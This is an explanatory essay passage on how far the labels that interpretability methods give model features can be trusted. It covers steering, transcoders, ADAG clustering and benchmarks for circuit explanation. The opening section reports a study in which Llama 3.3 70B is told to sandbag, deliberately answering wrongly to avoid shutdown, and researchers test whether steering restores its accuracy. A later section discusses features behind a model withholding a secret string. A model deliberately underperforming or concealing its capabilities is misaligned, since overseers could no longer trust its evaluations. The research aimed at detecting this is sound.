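One small experiment on the same model did test unrelated features, and they worked about as well as the relevant ones. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* is a post by independent researchers about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it got 58.6 per cent right. When they told it that a competent model would be judged dangerous and shut down, and that it should get as many answers wrong as possible, it got 15.6 per cent right.

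They then tried to recover the lost performance by steering 15 features, one at a time. Five had labels related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five had labels about expertise and accuracy, and five seemed unrelated. One label in the first group was "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which is close to a definition of sandbagging. The measure of success was

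recovery = (accuracy with steering − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

A recovery of 100 per cent would mean the model performed as well as it did without the instruction to fail. The last column below shows the reported recoveries converted to accuracy.

| Intervention on the sandbagging model | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.6% |
| Raise "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" | 21.8% | 25.0% |
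| Lower "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…" | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Lower "Random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Add a sentence saying this is not a test | 83.3% | 51.4% |

Steering the feature about misrepresenting capability produced a recovery of nearly 25 per cent. Steering a feature about probability problems did slightly better, and one about Japanese emoticons came close. With about 1,000 questions, the gap of 0.7 percentage points between the top two is well within sampling error. If the researchers had steered only the feature about misrepresenting capability, the result would have looked like support for its label.

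The questions have four options, so random guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. All three features moved the model from well below chance to roughly chance. To score 15.6 per cent, a model has to identify many of the right answers and avoid them. Steering that disrupted this avoidance, without restoring the model's tendency to answer correctly, would produce a recovery of about 22 per cent. The researchers themselves suggest that the steering may only have added noise.

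They also report that the features related to sandbagging did slightly better overall than the unrelated ones, but describe the results as mixed. The control also depends on labels, because the researchers used them to decide which features were unrelated. A stronger control would use randomly chosen features that are about as active on these prompts and measure the effect of pushing each one equally hard.

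### Naming features by their effects

If labels based on text are unreliable guides to behaviour, researchers could instead name features by the effects of steering them. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, did this with attribution graphs for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. In each of 100 prompts, they gave the model a random string such as "xhf2l1jk", told it that the string had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the string.

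To find "deception features", they started at words such as "hidden" and "private" in the graph and followed the edges towards the output, noting features linked to secrecy, concealment or negation. They then steered these features by adding or subtracting five times their activation, so a feature at strength 2 would go to 12 or −8. If the model switched between withholding the string and revealing it, they kept the features.

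This produced a list of 112 entries, although one feature appears three times under slightly different names and two others appear twice. The researchers tested the ten that occurred in the most prompts. Steering these down made the model reveal the string in every case where it had originally withheld it. Steering them up made the model withhold the string in 21 per cent of the cases where it had originally revealed it.

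The selection makes part of this result circular. Lim and colleagues called something a deception feature if steering it changed the answer, and then presented the changed answers as evidence that deception features influence deception. The selection and test prompts also appear to come from the same set. The control groups don't solve this, because their features came from the same list and had already passed the same test. They can show that some features on the list are stronger than others, but not that features on the list differ from features outside it.

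Within those limits, the comparison could have shown no difference, but it did show one. Two features, labelled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had many connections to the others in the top ten. Steering both down made the model reveal the string every time, compared with an average of 45.8 per cent of the time for other pairs from the top ten. So the graph seems to have helped identify the more influential features.

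When the researchers steered the top ten features up on prompts where the model already withheld the string, the model revealed it half the time. This also fits poorly with the idea that stronger activation of these features means more deception. Large changes in either direction could expose the string, perhaps because they disrupted the model's ability to follow the instruction.

The automated labels are fairly accurate here. Most contain words like "secret", "hidden" or "concealing", and steering the features affects whether the model keeps a secret. Only two of the 112 labels mention deception. The researchers introduced that term themselves by defining deception to include a model obediently protecting a password. To justify the broader term, they could select features using the password prompts and test them on a different kind of deception, such as lying about a role in a game.

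### Features that respond to the language of reasoning

Researchers have also named features by comparing how active they are on two kinds of text. If a feature is much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary writing, they may call it a reasoning feature and then treat it as part of how the model reasons. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tested features selected in this way. These features had no written labels from an explainer, so the experiment is about the name "reasoning" and the comparison used to assign it.

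The paper covers 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. For each feature, the researchers took its strongest activation in each excerpt and calculated

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration, found the words that most activated each feature, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. The simplest version used three words, which they placed at the start, scattered through the text, or substituted for existing words. They also tried short phrases and words with their usual context.

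Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active, depending on the configuration. This range includes effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the insertion method that worked best for each feature. In the 14 configurations in the paper's main tables, between 23 and 66 per cent of features showed large effects (d of at least 0.8).

A feature's sensitivity to a word doesn't always show that its label is wrong. Inserting "Texas" into a recipe should activate a Texas feature. But adding "wait" and "therefore" to a recipe doesn't add any reasoning, so a feature's activation on those words counts against the label "reasoning". Steering with a feature that responds to "wait" might still have a visible effect, because the model could write "wait" more often and then take longer over its answer. That wouldn't show that the feature carries out the reconsidering.

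The researchers examined 248 of the features that had passed the word test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature responded to, then tried to build two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half its maximum activation on reasoning text. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to below 5 per cent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds.

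None of the 248 features passed the test, and Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as tracking something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks". This is strong evidence that comparing two kinds of text is a poor basis for labeling a feature "reasoning". But the test is hard to pass, and Gemini both searched for the counterexamples and made the final classification. It would help to know how many features with simple, well-supported labels would pass the same test.

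The paper offers a reason why sparse dictionaries might favour such cues. Suppose a reasoning text adds 3 units of activity along one direction, for a recurring word, and 0.3 units along each of 100 other directions, for the many ways of expressing the reasoning itself. (The numbers are invented.) Both parts have the same total energy, since 3² = 9 and 100 × 0.3² = 9. A common way to enforce sparsity is to choose each feature strength z so as to minimise

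(original strength − z)² + λ|z|

where λ is the penalty for using the feature. The best choice is to subtract λ/2 from the strength and to use zero if nothing is left. With λ = 1, the recurring word keeps a strength of 2.5 and every one of the other 100 directions goes to zero. The dictionary preserves the cue and discards the part that varies. This is a simplified model in which the directions are already known, and the researchers offer it as motivation for their tests, not as proof of what happens in training.

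They also steered three of the features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, at twice their maximum activation. On AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7 per cent without steering and 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7 per cent with each feature steered. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it fell from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3 per cent. The paper describes the changes as minimal or negative, but some of these falls are large. The results give little information about whether the model uses these features for reasoning, because even if it does, pushing them far beyond their normal range could ruin its answers.

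The researchers limit their conclusion to single features chosen by this kind of comparison. The models may still reason, and sparse features may still contain information about reasoning. Reasoning might involve many features together, or features that respond partly to cues and partly to something deeper.

### When human judgements of meaning passed the test

Judgements about what features mean can also lead to a correct intervention. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used such judgements to make a classifier less biased. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to decide from short biographies whether each person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn to use gender instead of profession.

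The researchers traced a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions. For each feature, a person looked at the text that activated it and the tokens whose probability changed most when it was ablated, then judged whether it was relevant to someone's profession. The researchers ablated the 55 features judged irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

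| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy for gender measures how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so a fair classifier should score about 50 per cent. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst-scoring of the four groups. The fourth row shows a comparison where the researchers picked the features with the largest measured effect on gender, using data the human judges never had. Picking features by human judgement worked equally well overall and better for the worst group.

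This outcome could easily have contradicted people's judgements of the features. If the features they judged to be about gender had carried information about profession, removing them would have lowered accuracy for profession. If the features they kept had carried information about gender, the bias would have remained. General damage can't explain the result, because it would have pushed both accuracies towards 50 per cent, but accuracy for profession rose by 27 points.

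Unlike in the ablations by Patel and colleagues, the meanings assigned to the features also determined the intervention. Reading a feature differently could have meant keeping it instead of removing it, and enough wrong readings would have produced a worse classifier.

The experiment still supports a narrower claim than a labelled circuit makes. The judges were people who saw the effects of ablation as well as the activating text, so the result doesn't validate labels that a language model writes from excerpts alone. They also only had to decide whether to keep or remove each feature. If someone described a feature as responding to "she" when it really responded to women's first names, removing it would have been just as good a decision.

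## How can a stage be tested without relying on labels?

Marks and colleagues got good results from human judgement partly because their judges saw what each feature did as well as what activated it. Some newer methods go further and group features by their measured causes and effects, naming the groups only afterwards. A bad name can still mislead a reader, but it can't change which features are in the group.

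### Grouping neurons by their causes and effects

*ADAG* is the most complete example so far. It builds on *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as small and as accurate as circuits made of sparse features. They traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 influential neurons. They then picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked especially meaningful, and these fell into six groups that matched those of Lindsey and colleagues.

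Arora and colleagues call the match with the earlier groups striking, but they chose their neurons by reading labels, and the earlier groups were already public, so some of the match must come from the selection. Their steering results are better evidence. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

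*ADAG* takes the reading out of the grouping step. It starts with the same kind of neuron graph and computes two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt. One list records how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation. The other records how much the neuron contributed to each of the five most likely next tokens:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · (∂a/∂xᵢ)

output contribution to token j = a × (∂yⱼ/∂a)

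Here, a is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents token i, and yⱼ is the model's score for next token j. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit of activation raises the score for "Austin" by 0.5 and lowers the score for "Dallas" by 0.25. Its output contributions are then +1 for "Austin" and −0.5 for "Dallas". These numbers are estimates because the calculation, as in an attribution graph, freezes the attention patterns and treats the model as linear around one prompt.

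The next step is to compare neurons. For each pair, *ADAG* computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, p, and of their output lists, q. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

Two neurons that score 0.9 on both the input and output lists have a similarity of 0.9. If they score 0.9 on inputs but only 0.1 on outputs, their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. So neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions tend to end up in different groups. *ADAG* averages the similarities over all the prompts where both neurons appear, then groups the neurons with a standard clustering algorithm.

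The harmonic mean works as intended. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with about 10 per cent of pairs under k-means, a common clustering method. But the groups aren't sharply separated. Their average silhouette score was only 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16.

Language models first write labels at this stage. One explainer describes the input attributions and another describes the output contributions. A simulator predicts the attribution and contribution values from each candidate description, and *ADAG* keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the actual values. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the selected descriptions into a short name.

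Several choices in this process are still subjective. The researchers set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for state capitals and 20 for another task. Choosing labels by score also brings back some of the problems with explanation scores, particularly because the explainer and the simulator work from the same prompts. The final names aren't very stable either. Group 13 in the capitals experiment is called "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list and "Ohio Oklahoma" in another.

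### How much can nearby text explain?

Another reason not to rely on excerpts and promoted tokens, according to *ADAG*, is that a neuron's causes and effects may be far from the word where it is active. The paper took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 excerpts that most activated each one, and measured how much of the input attribution came from the eight preceding tokens. This nearby text explained the activations well only in the first three layers.

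The same problem appeared with outputs, mostly in the early layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position in the text than the one where the model made the prediction.

An explainer's excerpt is normally longer than eight tokens, so it may still contain the cause, but usually only the activating word is marked. If a neuron is active on "is" because "Dallas" came twelve tokens earlier, the explainer has to guess the connection. These measurements are for neurons, and sparse features could differ, though they also depend on attention for information about earlier words.

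### Removing groups from the Dallas question

The researchers tested each group by setting all its activations to zero and recording the most likely next tokens. A name beginning with "not" means that the group suppresses something.

| Group removed | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| none | Austin 96.5% |
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
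| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4% |
| Iowa Cedar Rapids | Austin 96.1% |

These results fit the names well. Without the neurons for saying a capital, the model names the state instead. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, it often starts to name the capital of some other southern state, as if the information about which state the question concerned were missing. Removing a group about Iowa makes almost no difference.

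The results for other states vary more. On a question about Georgia, the model preferred the wrong answer "Georgia" even before any group was removed. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group cut the probability of "Atlanta" to 5.5 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent after removing groups for unrelated places. On a question about California, removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1 per cent, only a few points lower than after removing unrelated groups. Either other neurons carry the same information for California or the model barely uses this group.

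*ADAG* also put the city and the state into a single group, whereas people had put them in two. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group gives good evidence that these neurons matter for finding the right state, but it can't show whether the model recalls Texas in a separate step, because it doesn't test the city and the state separately.

### Safety labels that pointed the wrong way

The second *ADAG* experiment shows why the names still need testing. In its prompt, a user complains about "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over from breakfast, can't remember which to take next, and is in a hurry. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of the prompt, and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0 to 88.5 per cent depending on the wording.

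*ADAG* traced all the variants and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. It then removed or doubled each group on the original prompt and collected 50 answers each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answers were harmful. Without steering, 28 per cent of the answers were harmful. The table shows the correlation between a group's attribution and the rate of harmful answers across the variants.

| Group | Correlation | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
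|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Removing the group "pills safety redirect" more than triples the rate of harmful answers, which fits its name. It is unclear from the name "ridiculous-to-introductory" how that group should affect harm, but its effects match its correlation.

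Two of the names are badly misleading. Removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful answers, while removing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group doubled them, so anyone who relied on the names to make the model safer would remove the wrong group. With 50 answers per condition, the standard error is about 6 or 7 percentage points, so neither result is likely to be due to chance. The effects of doubling these two groups are small enough to be noise.

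The correlations would have misled people in the same way. Across the variants, harmful answers were less common when attribution to "medication safety deflection" was higher, which may be why the name seemed apt. Removing the group should then have made harmful answers more common, but it made them less common. The same is true of "urgent medication reminders". In three of the five groups, correlations across naturally varying prompts were therefore a poor guide to the effect of an intervention.

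One likely reason is that the labels and the test concern different outputs. *ADAG* traced the model's activity just before the first word of its reply, so the output labels describe a group's influence on how the reply begins, whereas the judge rated whole answers. A group could make a cautious opening more likely and still be necessary for the model to give any advice at all. Similarly, the researchers think that the group labeled "urgent medication reminders" (elsewhere "medical pronouns") supports following instructions in general, and that removing it therefore prevents harmful answers without making the model more careful.

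That explanation could also cover the "safety deflection" group, because removing it also produced no harmful or incoherent answers. Reading the 50 answers would help settle this. If they ignore the question about pills, the model probably needs the group in order to engage with it.

The grouping was still useful, because the interventions could show that a group's name was wrong, and they did so for two of the five groups. Someone who had the same graph but skipped the interventions would have believed all five names.

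### Designing prompts to reveal a feature's role

Birardi and Paulo use another method, called probe prompting. A feature active on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt might respond to "is", to questions about places, or to a capital's name coming up. One prompt can't distinguish these possibilities, so they have a language model write four or five related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas", and record where each feature peaks in each one.

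Fixed rules use the record to assign each feature a role. If a feature nearly always peaks on the same content word, the rules treat it as representing that word. If it peaks on small words such as "is" or "the", is in layer 7 or later and meets a few other conditions, they treat it as promoting the nearby content word. One feature in layer 20 looked like a detector for "is" on the Dallas prompt. In the other prompts it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules classified it as "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and the same word form a group.

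On the Dallas graph, this put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups. About 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through them, compared with 30 per cent for the human annotation.

Birardi and Paulo extended their swapping test beyond Texas. They tried to change the answer for each state to the capital of every other state, then did the same with book authors, company founders and painters' first names. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer. The last column is for features chosen only by their influence in the graph, until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

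| Subject | Swaps | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

This is strong evidence that the groups contain the right kind of information, and the results in the last column rule out the possibility that any influential features would work. The controls also used the best steering strength found by a search, so the search alone can't explain the gap.

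The swaps are weaker evidence that the model looks up the state as a middle step, because a swap counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital groups worked, including the capital group alone. Amplifying features that promote "Sacramento" should produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model looks up a state. To test the middle step, researchers would have to count only the swaps that used the state group by itself.

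The groups also depend more on names than *ADAG*'s do, because a feature's name helps decide its group. The names come from measured peaks rather than the language model's judgment, but the model chooses the words that the features can peak on. If Texas is the only state in the probe prompts, a feature for the whole American South will peak on "Texas" and join the "Texas" group. A prompt about Oklahoma would expose the mistake. Birardi and Paulo propose adding such near misses but have not tried them. They set the thresholds in their rules by hand on early examples and have not measured how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

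### Labels from weights and circuits

If an analysis needs labels, it can at least derive them from the connections that the circuit claim is about. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for doing this with transcoder features.

WeightLens labels features without an explainer or a collection of text. It multiplies a feature's input weights by the representation of every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens with unusually high results. It also finds the earlier features with the strongest connections to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate and discards any token that doesn't activate the feature. Finally, it merges forms of the same word and uses the remaining tokens as the label.

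The last check matters because large weights don't guarantee that a connection is active in practice. It also limits WeightLens to features that respond to particular words regardless of context. For those features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues report labels at least as good as those from standard methods. Many of the features in a claim about stages depend on context, and WeightLens can't give them stable labels.

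CircuitLens is for these harder cases. It samples 100 activating excerpts from across a feature's range and traces which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention. It hides the rest of the text from the explainer and marks the later words that the feature helped produce. Instead of a paragraph with "is" highlighted, the explainer may get only "Dallas … is".

Before labelling, CircuitLens also groups the excerpts by what caused the activation. If features A, B and C contributed in one excerpt and B, C and D in another, the two excerpts share two of four causes, a similarity of 0.5. Excerpts with similar causes form a cluster, and the explainer describes each cluster separately, then merges the descriptions. A feature that is active on both Texan cities and cattle ranching might have two separate sets of causes, which a single list of excerpts would not show.

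CircuitLens still relies on a language model to word its labels, and it sorts the uses of one feature rather than sorting features into stages. It is useful for testing a stage because that model works from traced causes. A label such as "active when an earlier city name was in Texas" would therefore rest on evidence about the causal route as well as the topic.

### Circuits with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation of Llama or Gemma, which is a difficulty for all these methods. Khan, Kohli and colleagues avoid it in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) by using small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Each model starts as a short program, for example one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Earlier researchers had compiled such programs into transformers and then trained more natural-looking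 models to use the same components for the same steps.

The benchmark has 84 of these circuits with 163 components, mostly MLP layers and some attention heads. The agent gets the list of components and five examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it looks at activations, proposes a role, writes down what an intervention should show if the role is right, and then runs the intervention. It doesn't see the benchmark's five role categories until it has finished forming hypotheses.

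| Model behind the agent | Role category correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column makes the agents look better than they are, because one category accounts for 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would be right 44 per cent of the time. The description scores are more informative. They show that the agents often got the general kind of role right but the details wrong. Two language models judged the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score, so the numbers are somewhat conservative.

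People checked a sample and found that the hypotheses of the three proprietary models nearly always followed from their observations. Their tests were weaker. GPT-5.4 designed the best ones but often couldn't get its code to run, while Claude's code ran but tested its hypotheses less directly.

The benchmark also shows that an agent can identify a task without testing anything. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, the share of tasks identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their procedure. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description of the task is therefore poor evidence that an agent has examined the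 model's internals.

The agents had mixed success on a real model. Khan and colleagues tested them on a published ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Some of the components look important but have little causal effect. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly correctly. Gemini got seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that only correlated with the answer as a cause.

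The benchmark doesn't yet measure false alarms. Every component on the agent's list in the 84 small circuits has a real role, so an agent that always reports a role is never penalised for inventing one.

### When the graph itself is wrong

A test that doesn't use labels can still give a wrong result, because the features and edges come from a substitute for the model. For example, a transcoder might match an MLP layer's output but compute it differently.

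*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), from Anthropic, describes a very small case. The original layer takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each one separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns to do the same. When Olah repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data, the transcoder developed a feature just for that input.

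The transcoder does this because training rewards sparsity. Handling the repeated input properly takes three active features, one for each 1, while a memorised answer takes one. The output is identical, but the mechanism is not. Suppose the memorised feature adds

max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

to each of the first three outputs. (The numbers are invented.) For (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.5, the original layer returns (0.5, 1, 1), but this feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An attribution graph of the repeated input would show all three numbers jointly causing each output, and in the original layer they never interact.

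The feature's label could be perfectly accurate, since the feature really is active on just that input. Checking labels against text would therefore not reveal the problem. Olah found that the problem mostly disappeared when training also penalised differences in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah describes the note as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be the right goal in real models.

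Cross-layer transcoders can also hide a stage. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a hand-built network with two steps. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph would show one step where the network has two. Ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer kept both steps.

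The training penalty again explains why. Letting an active feature write to more layers adds little to the penalty. A common form of the penalty grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a feature that writes to four layers with equal strength incurs only twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer. Activating new features in the later layers would increase it more.

This seems to matter in real models too, though the evidence is less direct. The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B recites a software licence containing a list of verbs that ends in "sell". With per-layer transcoders, they found features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these changed "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence with a similar list, steering the same features favoured words such as "publishing" and "printing". They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer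 graph, which looked like pure memorisation. They say they don't know which graph is right.

This bias tends to hide middle steps, so it can't easily explain the "Texas" step in Anthropic's cross-layer graph of Haiku for the Dallas example. For the same reason, a missing step in such a graph is weak evidence that the model skips it.

The mismatch appears to be large in real transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that the Jacobians of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers and those of their transcoders had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

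Over half of all activity in the later layers comes from transcoder features that copy neurons. These usually include most of the features that reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. The other features can still help find fine-grained patterns. In a test on two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a feature that was active on the right phrase about 76 per cent of the time, but almost never found such a neuron. They are unsure whether the original model represents those patterns in the same way.

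Transcoders may be better than sparse autoencoders, the other common tool. In a testbed with known features, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that transcoder directions had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. It is sensible to trust a stage more if its features match neurons or reappear in a second dictionary, and to run the decisive interventions on the original model.

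### How strong is the evidence for a role?

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues has a table that grades evidence separately for each kind of claim. Two of its rows cover most of the evidence needed to support a claim about a stage.

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | selected activating examples | correct predictions on new text, both activating and not | survives near misses and counterexamples, and separates the feature from similar ones |
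| The feature has this role in the mechanism | features active together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | a targeted intervention has the predicted effect | changes of meaning with predictable results, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other routes or of the links between features |

Each row is graded separately, so strong evidence for a description doesn't raise the grade for a role. The *ADAG* result on Dallas is moderate evidence for a role, since the ablations had roughly the effects expected from the names. The state-capital swaps are stronger evidence because they changed the meaning in a controlled way and had matched baselines, but they didn't isolate the link from state to capital.

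### A practical protocol

The methods above can be combined into a test for a stage. Researchers have tried most of the parts, but not all together.

| Step | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Group features by measured causes and effects, and fix the groups before naming them | Yes, in *ADAG* |
| Hide the prompt and the answer from whoever names the groups | Proposal. Khan and colleagues withheld only the list of role categories |
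| Write down the expected direction of each intervention before running it | Yes, by Khan and colleagues' agents |
| Shuffle the labels among the groups and score the predictions again | Huang and colleagues did this for the activity of single neurons. For stages, it is a proposal |
| Include prompts that lack the expected step | In a small way, for one group of features. For annotators, it is a proposal |
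| Repeat the analysis with neurons or a second dictionary | Yes, but usually as a separate study |

Hiding the prompt from the annotator is easy. The annotator would name each group using only its excerpts, causes and effects, with the words of the traced prompt removed. If the annotator still names a group "Texas", the name can't have come from knowing that the question was about Dallas. A discrimination score could then show whether the name fits that group better than it fits neighbouring groups.

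A second person or model should see only the groups' names and predict in writing what removing or replacing each group will do. In the pill experiment, this would have recorded two clear failures. The scoring should include only groups that have some effect. Most of *ADAG*'s 64 groups changed almost nothing on the Dallas question, so a predictor who always wrote "no change" would have looked very accurate.

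Shuffling the names among the groups shows how many correct predictions to expect by chance. Suppose five groups have five distinct effects, and each name predicts a different one. On average, one prediction will be right after a shuffle, and all five will be right in only one of the 120 possible arrangements. Five correct predictions with the real names would therefore be good evidence for them, while two would be little better than chance.

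Measuring false alarms requires prompts that don't involve the step. For the work on cross-layer transcoders, researchers wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. Their features were active on 11 of the first set and none of the second. This is a useful check of selectivity, but the sample is small. With no false alarms in 20 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Getting that limit below 5 per cent takes about 60 prompts with no false alarms.

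Few prompts are certain to lack a step, but small networks with known mechanisms can be used instead. A single layer could compute the same function as the two-step logic network by using a lookup table, as the researchers who built that network point out. An annotator could receive both networks without being told which is which. Since their outputs are identical, it would need evidence from inside the networks to tell which one has a middle step. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

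The final test should check the link between stages, which is fairly simple in the Dallas example. A researcher can take the group that supposedly represents the state and replace its "Texas" activations with those from a prompt about California, using an error-preserving edit so that nothing else changes. The test is run on two prompts, one asking for the state's capital and the other for its largest city. If later features use the group to identify the state, the answers should become "Sacramento" and "Los Angeles". If the group only promotes words that often appear near "California", it should promote the same words both times. Anyone can write down these predictions beforehand, and the result doesn't depend on the group's label.
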